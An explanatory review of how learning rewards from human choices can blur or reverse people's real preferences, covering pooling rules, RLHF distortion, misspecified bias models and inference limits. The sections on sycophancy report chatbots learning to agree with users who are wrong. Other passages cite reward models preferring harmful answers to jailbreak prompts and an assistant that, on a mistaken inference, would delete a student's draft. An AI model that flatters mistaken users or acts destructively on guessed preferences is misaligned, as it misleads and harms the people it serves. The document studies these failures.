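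They also give a condition under which the ordinary fit does order options by average value. Each rater's departures from the average must behave like independent draws from the same distribution for every option, as they might if tastes were idiosyncratic. Opinions about the Pell Grant violate this condition because they vary far more than opinions about most other content.

#### Voting tactically

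Raters who understand the Borda count can gain by lying. Suppose the 60 curry lovers claim to prefer salad to soup. Curry's average win rate stays at 60%, salad's rises to 50% and soup's falls to 40%, so curry now comes first. The fit also ranks salad above soup, although all 100 diners really prefer soup.

#### Detecting disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose fitting a range of values to each option instead of a single number, so that a wide range indicates disagreement. They tested this on a public dataset in which some raters had been told to pick the more helpful of two answers and others the less harmful one. The reward model's input didn't include which instruction a rater had followed. In one version of the method, that input explained 89% of the variation in value for the helpfulness judgements and 77% for the harmlessness judgements, but only 53% when the two were mixed.

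On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on judgements of both helpfulness and harmlessness preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. A model trained only on harmlessness did so 3.7% of the time, but was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. Scoring each answer near the bottom of its range of estimated scores lowered the rate of harmful preferences from 25.1% to 13.4%, and reduced accuracy on helpfulness only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

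This kind of caution would not bring back the Pell Grant, though. The bottom of its range reflects the students who don't need it.

### When everyone agrees and the model doesn't

A Borda count never reverses a unanimous preference if raters answer honestly and compare all pairs equally often. If everyone prefers soup to salad, soup does at least as well as salad against every other dish. This guarantee holds only if the model can give each option any score. But real reward models must score answers they have never seen, so they calculate scores from features.

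*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that when rewards are weighted sums of features, the Bradley-Terry fit can rank one answer above another even though every rater prefers the second. The proof uses three answers, A, B and C, and a near-copy of each.

Suppose the features are jokes and examples, both measured relative to answer C. Sixty per cent of raters give jokes a weight of 1 and examples a weight of 4. The other 40% give jokes a weight of −1 and examples a weight of 0. Everyone ranks all six answers without error.

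| Answer | Jokes | Examples | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 6 | −2 | 0.53 |
| A-copy | 1.9 | 1 | 5.9 | −1.9 | 0.51 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 5 | −1 | 0.31 |
| B-copy | 0.9 | 1 | 4.9 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C-copy | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.02 |

Everyone prefers C-copy to C, the larger group because it has more examples and the smaller group because it has fewer jokes. But the fitted weights are about 0.22 for jokes and 0.09 for examples, so the model ranks C above C-copy.

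The fit gives too little relative weight to examples because most of the comparisons provide little evidence about them. A and B differ only in jokes, and A beats B 60% of the time. B beats C at the same rate, so there is little evidence that the examples in B add anything. Only the comparison between C and its copy clearly shows that examples matter. Those two answers are so similar that the model predicts close to 50:50 whichever way it ranks them, so ranking them wrongly worsens the fit very little.

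The raters also lose very little here, only 0.1. The theorem shows that a unanimous reversal can happen, but it doesn't show that such reversals are common or cause large losses. Large reward models also learn their own features, so they are less constrained than a model with two fixed features.

Ge and colleagues prove that changing the curve doesn't solve the problem, because every loss function of the usual convex kind can fail in the same way. Training on the majority's verdict for each pair, instead of on individual judgements, guarantees the majority's ranking whenever a weighted sum of features can produce it. But they show that any rule based only on majority verdicts can still reverse a unanimous preference, because it treats a 51% majority the same as a unanimous one.

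Their repair uses each option's Copeland score, the number of other options it beats by a majority. It considers only the options that some weighted sum could put first without reversing any unanimous preference, and gives first place to the one with the highest score. It then fills each lower place in the same way. In the example, this restores the larger group's full ranking, with C-copy above C.

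The method requires the majority's preference for each pair of options and a list of the unanimous preferences, and developers would have to estimate both from a few comparisons per rater. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes an algorithm that handles partial preferences and majority cycles. On synthetic and real data, it violated unanimous and majority preferences less often than the linear Bradley-Terry fit did. Running it efficiently with many options remains an open problem.

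### Options that shouldn't matter

If the canteen took salad off the menu, diners would compare only curry and soup, and curry would win. Salad therefore changes the winner even though it comes last. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) tested this effect by training policies on synthetic preferences. With two options, RLHF almost always chose the one that the majority preferred. When a third option was added, it almost always chose the other of the original two. Maximal lotteries, a voting rule that selects a mixture of options that no other mixture beats in most comparisons, stayed with the majority's choice both times.

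The Boltzmann model assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means the relative odds of choosing two options don't depend on what else is available. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) illustrates why this fails for language. Suppose a chatbot has to guess a person's favourite pet, and half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats. If the possible answers are "dog" and "cat", each gets half the votes. Adding "feline" should split the cat lovers' votes and leave "dog" at 50%, but the model predicts a third for each answer.

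Pooling can reverse the majority's preference when raters choose from three or more answers at a time. Suppose 60% of raters prefer one kind of answer and 40% prefer another, and each question offers two answers of the popular kind and one of the unpopular kind. The majority splits its votes evenly between the two popular answers, so each gets 30%, while the unpopular answer gets 40%. The fitted reward then favours the unpopular kind by ln(40/30) = 0.29. With one answer of each kind, it would favour the popular kind by ln(60/40) = 0.41.

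The incentive is perverse because the more often a model produces the kind of answer people like, the more those answers split the vote. If a model gives the popular kind 80% of the time and four of its answers are sampled per question, the fitted reward favours the unpopular kind unless more than about 66% of people prefer the popular one.

Xu and colleagues reproduced the effect with a real reward model. They asked whether the physicist Robert Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, and took short answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. Simulated raters chose GPT-4's answers about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on one answer from each source picked the preferred answer in about 70% of tests. When each question had one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, its accuracy fell below 50%. This happened because three answers sharing 70% of the votes get about 23% each,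 less than the 30% for the single short answer.

Comparing two answers at a time prevents vote-splitting within a question, but some training methods still have a similar problem. Inclusive learning, for example, trains a chatbot to give each answer in proportion to its popularity. Suppose 60% of people prefer an idea that the chatbot can phrase in 10 ways, and 40% prefer one that it can phrase in 100 ways. Each phrasing of the popular idea should be 1.5 times as likely as each phrasing of the other, so the popular idea appears only 15/(15 + 100) = 13% of the time. This method would tend to favour long answers, because they can be phrased in more ways than short ones.

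Giving near-duplicates less weight can help. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) cites a 2025 result that a suitable reweighting of the Bradley-Terry loss makes the ranking robust to them.

### How far below the best average?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how far pooling can reduce average welfare. They assume that each user has their own Bradley-Terry model, with values between 0 and 1, and that all users share the same rationality parameter β. A method's distortion is the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method achieves, in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 means that the method achieves the best average value in every population.

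Some loss is unavoidable. If each user gives one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

At β = 5, this is about 2.5. Suppose 2.5% of users value one option at 1 and every other option at 0. The remaining 97.5% value that option at 0 and every other option at 0.01. The first option then wins about half of its comparisons, because a few users almost always choose it and the rest are nearly indifferent. Comparisons among the other options are also 50:50, so the data don't distinguish the first option from the others, even though its average value is 0.025 and theirs is about 0.01.

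RLHF's distortion can exceed this minimum. If nothing restricts which answers the chatbot can be trained to give, the distortion is at most the square of the expression above, or about 6.4 at β = 5. But developers normally keep the trained chatbot close to the model they started from, and then the distortion can grow exponentially with β.

For example, suppose β is 10 and there are three answers.

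| Answer | Value to 999 users in 1,000 | Value to the remaining user | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0 | 0.100 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.999 |

Nearly everyone prefers C so strongly that A and B hardly ever beat it. Most of B's few wins over C come from the one user who loves B. B beats C in about 0.10% of their comparisons, and A beats C in about 0.06%. If C appears in the data more than about 1,100 times as often as A or B, these rare wins outweigh the direct comparisons between A and B, and the fit ranks B above A.

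This would do no harm if the chatbot could give answer C. But if the starting model almost never produces C, training can only favour A or B, and it favours B. Users get a hundredth of the average value they could have had, and 99.9% of them would have preferred A.

The example depends on a large mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the starting model gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match. They do show that no value of β limits the loss if developers choose the two answers in each comparison in a correlated way. The same concern applies to Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that uses a Bradley-Terry fit and shows new and highly ranked models more often.

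Nash learning from human feedback applies the idea behind maximal lotteries to chatbots. It achieves the lowest possible distortion, regardless of which pairs people compare or how close the chatbot must stay to its starting point.

### Why chatbots drift towards agreement

Pooled judgements can also teach a chatbot to agree with users who are wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes this more common. They take a prompt that reveals a false belief and sort the possible answers into those that agree with it and those that correct it. If training reaches its theoretical optimum,

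change in the share of agreeing answers = Cov(A, exp(k·r)) / E[exp(k·r)]

where A is 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correction, r is the learned reward, and k is the strength of optimisation. The covariance and the average are over the starting model's answers. Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when it goes together with a high exp(k·r).

Under weak optimisation, this means that agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections. Strong optimisation depends more on the highest-reward answers and can have the opposite effect. Suppose half of the starting model's answers agree, each with a reward of 1, and the other half are corrections. Of the corrections, 90% have a reward of 0 and 10% have a reward of 5, for an average of 0.5. Under weak optimisation (k = 0.1), the share of agreeing answers rises slightly, from 50% to 50.9%. Under strong optimisation (k =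 1), it falls to 14.7%, because training heavily favours the few corrections with a reward of 5.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken belief or challenge to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

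They then had a chatbot write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made agreement more common on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less common on the others. Both effects were in the direction expected from the theory. The chatbot also agreed with mistaken users more often after RLHF than before it.

The reward models had at most about 7 billion parameters, so the 30–40% figure may not apply to the much larger models that leading companies use. Shapira and colleagues also produced the two kinds of answer with different instructions, so some of the gap could reflect a preference for an encouraging tone.

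#### Four answers

Shapira and colleagues measure how strongly raters favour agreement by the average log-odds that an agreeing answer beats a correction. If a Bradley-Terry model can reproduce the raters' choices exactly, the learned reward favours agreement whenever the raters do. When no single reward function fits those choices, the learned reward can favour corrections even though the raters favour agreement.

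In the counterexample, answers A and B agree with the user, and C and D correct the user's mistake. The starting model gives A 10% of the time, B 50%, C 30% and D 10%.

| | Chance of beating C | Chance of beating D |
|---|---|---|
| A (agrees) | 41.4% | 12.6% |
| B (agrees) | 35.6% | 98.0% |

The average log-odds, weighted by how often the answers occur, are +0.316 in favour of agreement. But the best Bradley-Terry fit gives agreeing answers an average reward 0.066 lower than it gives corrections.

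The fit fails because the preferences form a cycle. B usually beats D, D beats C 94.4% of the time, and C usually beats B. A group of raters with different priorities can easily produce this pattern.

Whether the raters lean towards agreement or correction depends on the measure. The log-odds favour agreement, mostly because B wins 98% of the time against D, which counts as +3.89. Counting wins favours correction, since agreeing answers win only 48.4% of their comparisons with corrections, and the best fit always reproduces that overall rate. In this example the mismatch even helps, because it makes the chatbot more willing to correct people.

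Shapira and colleagues also prove that if the raters' average log-odds favour agreement by more than a multiple of the model's average error on these pairs, the learned reward favours agreement too. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of agreeing answers, just large enough to stop training from making agreement more common. This requires a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, and they haven't tested the proposal themselves.

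### Estimating only the sign

Some researchers no longer try to infer how much better one option is, only which is better. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) try to infer the sign of the average preference in a population whose members have different preferences.

They first show that if the features are normally distributed, the ordinary fit produces weights proportional to an average of people's own weights, in which each person counts in proportion to how unpredictable their choices are. People with predictable choices therefore count least. If someone's chance of choosing one option in a pair is p, their unpredictability on that pair is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for somebody equally likely to choose either option and about 0.01 for somebody who is 99% sure.

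Suppose 70% of people value an option at 1, 30% value it at −5, and everyone values the alternative at 0. The option's average value is −0.8, but people choose it 51.4% of the time, so its fitted value is +0.06. If the 30% valued it at −100, the average would be −29.3, but the fitted value would fall only to about +0.05.

The sign estimator replaces the usual loss with the number of times the model's ranking disagrees with the raters' choices, so a confident mistake adds no more to that count than a narrow one. The model then follows the majority on each pair as far as it can, and in the canteen it would put curry first.

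The majority picks the option with the higher average value if people's departures from the average are symmetric, meaning that for every person who likes an option more than average by some amount, another likes it less by the same amount. Two options with the same average value then split the pooled choices exactly 50:50, and any difference in average value shifts the majority toward the option with the higher average. The ordinary fit can be biased even under this assumption.

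Aouad and colleagues tested the estimator on 200 "digital twins", language-model imitations of real people based on their answers to about 500 questions. The twins judged 43,834 pairs of chatbot answers. The angle between the estimated weights and the true average weights was 63° with the ordinary fit and 41° with the sign estimator. An angle of 90° would mean no relationship and 180° a complete reversal, so the ordinary fit blurred the average preference without reversing it overall. It still ranked about 12–13% of pairs backwards, compared with about 8% for the sign estimator. The twins did not satisfy the sign estimator's symmetry assumption, so the method tolerates some violations of it.

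The sign estimator would make the same mistake as the ordinary fit in the 70/30 and Pell Grant examples, where a minority has much more at stake than the majority. Its error also shrinks slowly, with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data.

*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) uses majority votes to improve a policy when the link function may not be logistic. The algorithm makes a small random change to the policy, and raters compare batches of behaviour from before and after. If most votes favour the changed policy, the algorithm moves the policy in that direction, and otherwise it moves it the opposite way. The method doesn't require the link function to be known. It assumes only that better behaviour is more likely to win and that equally good behaviour wins half the time.

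Zhang and Ying prove that the algorithm converges to a policy that no small change would noticeably improve, which may not be the best one. The error from having a limited number of votes shrinks with the fourth root of that number, so halving it takes 16 times as many votes per step. Larger batches also help, because they average out chance differences, but people find them harder to judge. The proof assumes that all the votes reflect one true reward function. If users of the college chatbot voted on whether it should mention the Pell Grant, the algorithm would remove the mention, just as the ordinary fit does.

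## Does a more detailed human model prevent reversals, or cause new ones?

Many of the reversals so far came from a human model that left something out, such as the soup's place in the queue or a security flaw the rater never noticed. Adding the missing factor can correct the inference, but only if the observer knows the size and direction of the bias and who has it. For example, an observer who knows that position lowers the log-odds of curry by 0.8 can add the 0.8 back and recover the woman's preference exactly.

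### What a known bias reveals

Biased behaviour can reveal more about a person's preferences than rational behaviour does, as Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) showed in *Human irrationality*. A perfectly rational diner takes curry every day whether its utility to her is 1 or 2 higher than the other dish's, so her choices don't show how strongly she prefers it. A Boltzmann-rational diner with β = 1 takes curry on 73% of days if the difference is 1 and 88% if it is 2, so the frequency of her mistakes reveals the strength of her preference.

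Systematic biases can help in the same way. In one of Chan and colleagues' simulations, a walker crosses a small sheet of ice with holes and two prizes. A far-sighted walker detours around a hole to reach a prize worth 4, whether the other prize is worth 1 or nothing. A walker who plans only five steps ahead goes for the smaller prize if it is worth 1, but not if it is worthless. An observer who knows the walker is short-sighted can therefore tell whether the smaller prize is worth 1 or nothing, which the far-sighted walker's route would not reveal.

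From some squares, a walker who plans at most four steps ahead can't see the better prize and heads for the other one. An observer who assumes the walker is Boltzmann-rational concludes that the better prize can't be worth much more to the walker than the other. This only blurs the inferred preference if the better prize is a long way off. But the inference could easily be reversed if that prize is just one step beyond the walker's horizon, since a far-sighted walker would take one more step for a better prize.

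Chan and colleagues also simulated a driver merging between two slower cars. The observer knew how far ahead the driver planned. In one test, the observer had to work out which of four weights the driver put on keeping to a target speed. In another, a different method estimated all the driver's weights. The table converts their results into probabilities and angles.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Typical probability given to the true speed weight | Angle between inferred and true weights |
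|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 3° |
| 5 | 44% | 20° |
| 7 | 25% | 70° |

The observer began with four equally likely weights, so a final probability of about 25% means it learned almost nothing from the most far-sighted driver. That driver merged similarly whatever the weight, while the short-sighted drivers left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. None of the angles exceeds 90°, so even the worst estimate is blurred and not reversed overall. The angles probably understate the error, because the search for the weights started from the true ones.

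Assuming the wrong human model harmed inference far more than the biases themselves did. When the observer treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. The score in these tests heavily penalises confident mistakes, so a few of them could account for much of the poor result. The score also doesn't distinguish between inferring the opposite preference and settling on some other wrong answer.

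### Learning the bias from data

Chan and colleagues could give the observer the right bias because they had simulated the people themselves. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the bias. They trained a neural network as the planner, which maps a person's reward function to their behaviour, and then searched for the rewards that would make the network behave as the person had.

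Some combination of bias and reward can explain any behaviour, so the researchers had to add assumptions. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. In addition, one version of the method used tasks in which they already knew what the person wanted, and another started from a rational planner and adjusted it to fit the person.

The tests used 12 simulated people in 14-by-14 grids with seven good or bad squares. Some of the people were rational, and others discounted hyperbolically, planned only a few steps ahead, or were too sure or too unsure of where their moves would take them. Half of the 12 also had Boltzmann noise. The table shows what share of the possible reward a plan collected when it was based on the inferred rewards, averaged over all 12 people. Every row used the same kind of network.

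| Human model | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed to be perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Assumed to be Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learned, with known rewards for 7,000 tasks | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from a rational planner | 86.4% |
| Learned, with neither | 2.6% |

Learning the bias helped, but only with an extra assumption. The network in the last row recovered almost nothing of what people wanted, yet it was the best at predicting what they did. In new grids it predicted 72.4% of the rational person's moves, compared with 63.6% for the network that started from a rational planner. A human model can therefore predict behaviour well and still be useless for inferring preferences. The 2.6% suggests that the inferred rewards were unrelated to the true ones rather than fully reversed, because fully reversed rewards would have sent the plan to the squares people most wanted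 to avoid.

The benefit also depended on the person. For a noisy person who discounted hyperbolically and didn't foresee their own changes of mind, assuming Boltzmann rationality recovered 77.3% of the reward, while learning from known tasks recovered 98.5%. But the network planned imprecisely, and for the rational person it recovered 86.9% of the reward, compared with 98.1% for an exact calculation.

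That exact calculation assumed everyone was rational, yet it recovered at least 96% for most of the biased people without noise and 87.5% for the short-sighted one. For someone whose only fault was noise, it recovered 8.7%. In these grids, treating random slips as deliberate choices did much more harm than overlooking a bias.

More recent models add detail but still depend on assumptions. *More Than Irrational* (2025) explains some irrational behaviour by imperfect memory and infers each person's memory limits from their actions. It assumes that both the person and the observer know how the environment works, which rules out false beliefs like that of the London visitor who looks the wrong way. It also describes its memory model as probably too simple for realistically sophisticated people.

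### When the correction is too large

Suppose the observer corrects for a bias of b̂ when the real bias is b. The earlier formula becomes

fitted difference = Δ + (b − b̂)/β

so only the remaining error, b − b̂, affects the result. If it pushes against the true preference and is larger than β·Δ in size, the inference has the wrong sign. An excessive correction can do this as easily as a missing one, but it affects different people.

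In the table, the soup's position actually lowers the log-odds of choosing curry by 0.8, and β is 1. One diner prefers curry by 0.5 and another prefers soup by 0.5. The last column assumes that preferences across many pairs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Bias the observer corrects for | Fitted value, curry lover (+0.5) | Fitted value, soup lover (−0.5) | Pairs reversed |
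|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | −1.3 | 29% |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.9 | 16% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0% |
| 1.2 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 16% |
| 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 29% |

An observer who makes no correction gets the curry lover wrong, while one who makes twice the right correction gets the soup lover wrong by mistaking a real liking for soup for an effect of the queue. On these assumptions, any correction in the right direction is better than none if it is less than twice the size of the bias. Similarly, in Chan and colleagues' simulations, an observer who knew the kind of bias but not its strength did better in many cases than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality.

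Correcting for the wrong kind of bias is more dangerous. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An observer who wrongly blames hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. Software that acted on this inference could delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

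#### Two smokers

On reflection, Ruth thinks smoking a cigarette is better than not smoking, by 1 on the reward scale. Sam thinks on reflection that it is worse by 1, but his craving adds 2 to his log-odds of smoking. With β = 1, both have log-odds of 1 and smoke on 73% of occasions.

| Human model | Inferred value for Ruth (true +1) | Inferred value for Sam (true −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | +1 | +1 |
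| Addicted, with a craving of 2 | −1 | −1 |

Each model gets one smoker's preference right and reverses the other's. An assistant that assumes everyone is rational would keep Sam supplied with cigarettes, and one that assumes everyone is addicted would hide Ruth's. Ruth could complain, but an assistant convinced that she is addicted might attribute her complaint to the craving too.

Averaging doesn't solve the problem. If 70% of smokers are like Sam and the rest are like Ruth, the average craving is 1.4. Correcting everybody by 1.4 gives an inferred preference of −0.4 for both types, which has the wrong sign for every smoker like Ruth. The observer needs to know which smokers are like Ruth, and these choices don't show it.

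### Which mistake is safer?

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) report in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that an observer who is unsure how reliable someone is does better to guess too low than too high. In simulated grids, overestimating β, the rationality parameter, led to much worse inferences, while underestimating it did comparatively little harm.

Suppose an observer knows that a diner prefers either curry or soup by 0.5, and other evidence puts the odds at 10 to 1 that she prefers curry. She then chooses soup once. If the observer assumes that β is 1, the odds fall to about 6 to 1, still in favour of curry. If the observer assumes that β is 10, the same choice shifts the odds to about 15 to 1 in favour of soup. If her β is really 1 and she chose soup by mistake, the observer who assumed 10 has inferred the opposite of her true preference from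 one choice.

Underestimating β can leave an observer wrong for longer. If she prefers soup and almost never picks curry by mistake, the observer who assumes a β of 1 keeps believing she prefers curry until her fifth soup lunch in a row, though the belief weakens with every lunch.

This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's proof that a wrong β leaves the order of policies unchanged. Their proof applies to an observer who knows the person's behaviour fully and can scale the rewards freely, whereas Ghosal and colleagues' observers saw five pieces of feedback and chose among 1,000 fixed reward functions. A lower β also doesn't remove a steady bias, since the observer who overlooks the soup's head start still infers a preference for soup, but more slowly.

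Estimating β from tasks with known rewards improved inferences about biased people who were short-sighted or who judged an experience by its most intense moment, but not about optimists who overestimated their chances of a good outcome. In a study with seven real people, it helped when they had to steer through a grid with slippery controls. It made little difference when they compared two routes, which they did almost perfectly. These tests measured lost reward, so they don't show how many inferred preferences were reversed.

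#### Teaching or just walking

People sometimes act in order to teach an observer what they want. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether a robot should expect this. In their example, a robot watches somebody walk and has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, someone who is just walking takes the grass half the time and the pavement half the time, while someone who is teaching always takes the grass, to show the robot that it is allowed.

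If the person takes the pavement, a robot that assumes they are just walking lowers the probability that grass is fine from 50% to 33%. A robot that assumes they are teaching lowers it to zero. If the person was in fact just walking and doesn't mind grass, the second robot is now certain, wrongly, that grass is not fine. The first robot makes a milder mistake if the person was teaching, because its conclusion is too weak but in the right direction.

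Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds in any task where person and robot share a goal. A literal robot, which assumes the person is not teaching, does at least as well with a teacher as with a non-teacher, because the teacher has adapted her actions to that robot. With a non-teacher, the literal robot does at least as well as a robot that assumes she is teaching, because the literal robot's model of her is correct. So mistaking a non-teacher for a teacher never turns out better than the opposite mistake. The proof assumes that the robot makes the best use of its human model and that the person's attempt at teaching does no harm.

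They tested this on the behaviour of 60 people in grids where each of three tile colours was either safe or lost the player points. Some people played only for themselves, and others knew that a learner would watch. As the theory predicts, the robot that expected teaching did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. Even with people who were trying to teach, the literal robot did slightly better than the robot that expected teaching, although that difference was not statistically significant. One reason is that not everyone taught in the way the model described, and the teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of the people who had been asked to teach.

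A more detailed model that mixed teaching with ordinary behaviour predicted people's moves much better, but the robot's inferences didn't improve. Milli and Dragan show with a small example that better prediction can make inference worse. In canteen terms, suppose three diners prefer soup and six prefer curry. Two of the soup lovers take soup and one takes salad, while four of the curry lovers take curry and two take salad. An accurate human model gives these proportions, while a faulty one has two thirds of curry lovers taking salad. An observer using either model wrongly assumes that the two tastes are equally common.

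When someone takes salad, the observer with the accurate model puts the chance that they prefer curry at 50%. The observer with the faulty model puts it at 67%, which is correct because the two errors cancel. Correcting one error in a human model can thus make the inference worse if that error was offsetting another. This is compatible with Hong and colleagues' bound, which limits how wrong the inferred reward can be but does not guarantee that every improvement in the model will help.

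### Language models as models of people

A developer can ask a language model what people would do, or what their choices mean, instead of writing down a human model. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested this on nearly 10,000 choices between gambles. People's choices correlated at 0.48 with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher average payoff. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what people would choose, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with that rule and 0.61 with what people did. Its predictions of what monkeys would choose were less rational and closer to people's actual choices.

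If a language model makes the same assumption when it infers preferences, it errs in the direction that Ghosal and colleagues found more harmful. In another of Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o ranked choices of sweets by how strongly each suggested a liking for a particular sweet. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.97 with people's, and 0.87 for choices between electric shocks. People also tend to assume that others choose rationally, so a person checking the model's inferences would be likely to share its mistakes. For example, both might conclude that the woman with her soup likes soup.

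Those models date from 2024, but newer ones made a similar mistake in a game studied in *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025). Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a given fraction of the average wins. If the fraction is two thirds and everyone reasons perfectly, everyone picks 0. Real people usually pick higher numbers, so a player who expects perfect reasoning loses. The language models often lost this way by playing "too smart", according to HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*. The models included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, as The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* reports.

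Studies of the choices that language models make for themselves have more mixed results. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) finds that reasoning models maximise expected gains unless told otherwise. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) describes human-like biases in models' choices between lotteries, such as overweighting small probabilities. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) find that more advanced models respond more like humans in tasks about preferences, but often respond rationally in tasks about beliefs. These results don't settle how well models understand people, because a model could choose rationally itself and still predict that people won't.

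Even a model that reacts as people do may do so for different reasons. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, gave 12 language models choices between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. When the prompt presented the purchase as a treat rather than a practical necessity, the average model was more than twice as likely to pick the expensive product. People shift the same way. According to the theory of human choice that the study tested, they do so because they care more about quality and less about price. Only 26% of model-prompt combinations showed both changes, and 12% showed the opposite of both.

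A developer who used such a model to simulate shoppers could correctly predict that they would buy the expensive jam as a treat, but be wrong about whether a discount would matter to them. Still, the basic signs were right in every model whose weights Sun and colleagues could estimate: higher quality and lower prices made a product more likely to be chosen.

### What if there is no inner preference?

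Every correction so far depends on there being a preference underneath the bias. The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden dispute this in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They argue that behavioural economists picture a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts its choices, and try to work out what the agent would choose without the shell. They object that there is no reason in psychology to think such an agent exists, or to expect its preferences to stay the same across contexts.

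Suppose the canteen swaps the order of the soup and curry every day, and the woman usually takes whichever comes first. Her log-odds of taking curry are −0.3 when soup is first and 1.3 when curry is. An observer who treats position as a bias takes the midpoint, 0.5, as her real preference. But perhaps she makes no mistake on either day, and a dish appeals to her more when she sees it first. If reflection wouldn't lead her to favour one dish regardless of order, she has no overall preference for an observer to reverse.

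The theory that Sun and colleagues tested describes people similarly. A farm shop leads people to see jam as a luxury and attend to its quality, while a convenience store leads them to see it as a staple and attend to its price. Someone may therefore prefer the fancy jar in the farm shop and the cheap one in the convenience store without being wrong about either.

Separating preferences from errors doesn't guarantee consistent inferences either. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted models of both to language-model agents' answers to questions about their preferences. In the final round of several games, when the agents had no later moves to consider, they earned more for themselves than the fitted models predicted. An observer would therefore infer less selfish preferences from the agents' answers than from their play.

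*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) offers a general method for describing imperfect decisions, but the researcher has to specify the standard of ideal behaviour in advance. The researcher can then use the data to measure how far someone departs from that standard, but not to tell whether the standard was the right one.

One reply is that a factual mistake by the person can explain many reversals without assuming an inner agent. The visitor to London who steps in front of a car would step back if he saw it. The shopper who overlooked the cheaper pack of peanuts, the player who had the controls backwards and the rater who missed a hidden error would also choose differently if they knew. The objection doesn't apply to the hospitals that seemed to like high prices or the workers who seemed to pay for danger either, because they had made no mistake and the observer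 was wrong about what was on offer.

Another reply is to rank two options only when a person's choices agree across contexts, much as Bernheim and Rangel do. If the woman preferred curry by 1.0, she would choose it more often than soup in both positions, and an observer who inferred the opposite would be wrong whether or not she had an inner agent. At 0.5, the dish she chooses more often depends on position, so this approach gives no ranking. The reply therefore concedes the objection for preferences that context can overturn, but not for others.

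The claim that an inferred preference is reversed is harder to defend in cases of temptation. The walker who ends up in the doughnut shop, the person who watches videos until two in the morning and the smoker who wishes he didn't smoke may all know the relevant facts. The claim gives more weight to what they want when they are away from the temptation than to what they want when they face it. People often make the same choice themselves, as Mischel's children did when they preferred to have the small prize covered. The claim is fairly secure for Sam if he says he would rather not smoke both when he is away from cigarettes and when a packet is in front of him. If he says it only when he is away from them, the observer has to decide which of his two answers counts.

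## Can behaviour alone tell a preference from its opposite?

Ruth and Sam smoke equally often, although on reflection Ruth wants the cigarettes and Sam doesn't. An observer might be able to tell them apart by watching for longer, or in more situations, such as when the nearest packet is a mile away. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that any person could have a double who wants exactly the opposite and behaves identically in every situation. Even an observer who knew what a person would do in every situation couldn't tell which of the two they were watching.

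### Two players, one set of moves

Armstrong and Mindermann split a person's policy π into a reward function R and a planner p, which includes the person's biases. They call a pair (p, R) compatible with the person if p(R) = π. The observer knows only π and has to work out both parts. This is like knowing only that two numbers multiply to 12. They could be 3 and 4 or −3 and −4.

To construct the double, define the negated planner −p as the one that treats each reward function as p would treat its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then give this planner the reward function −R:

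(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

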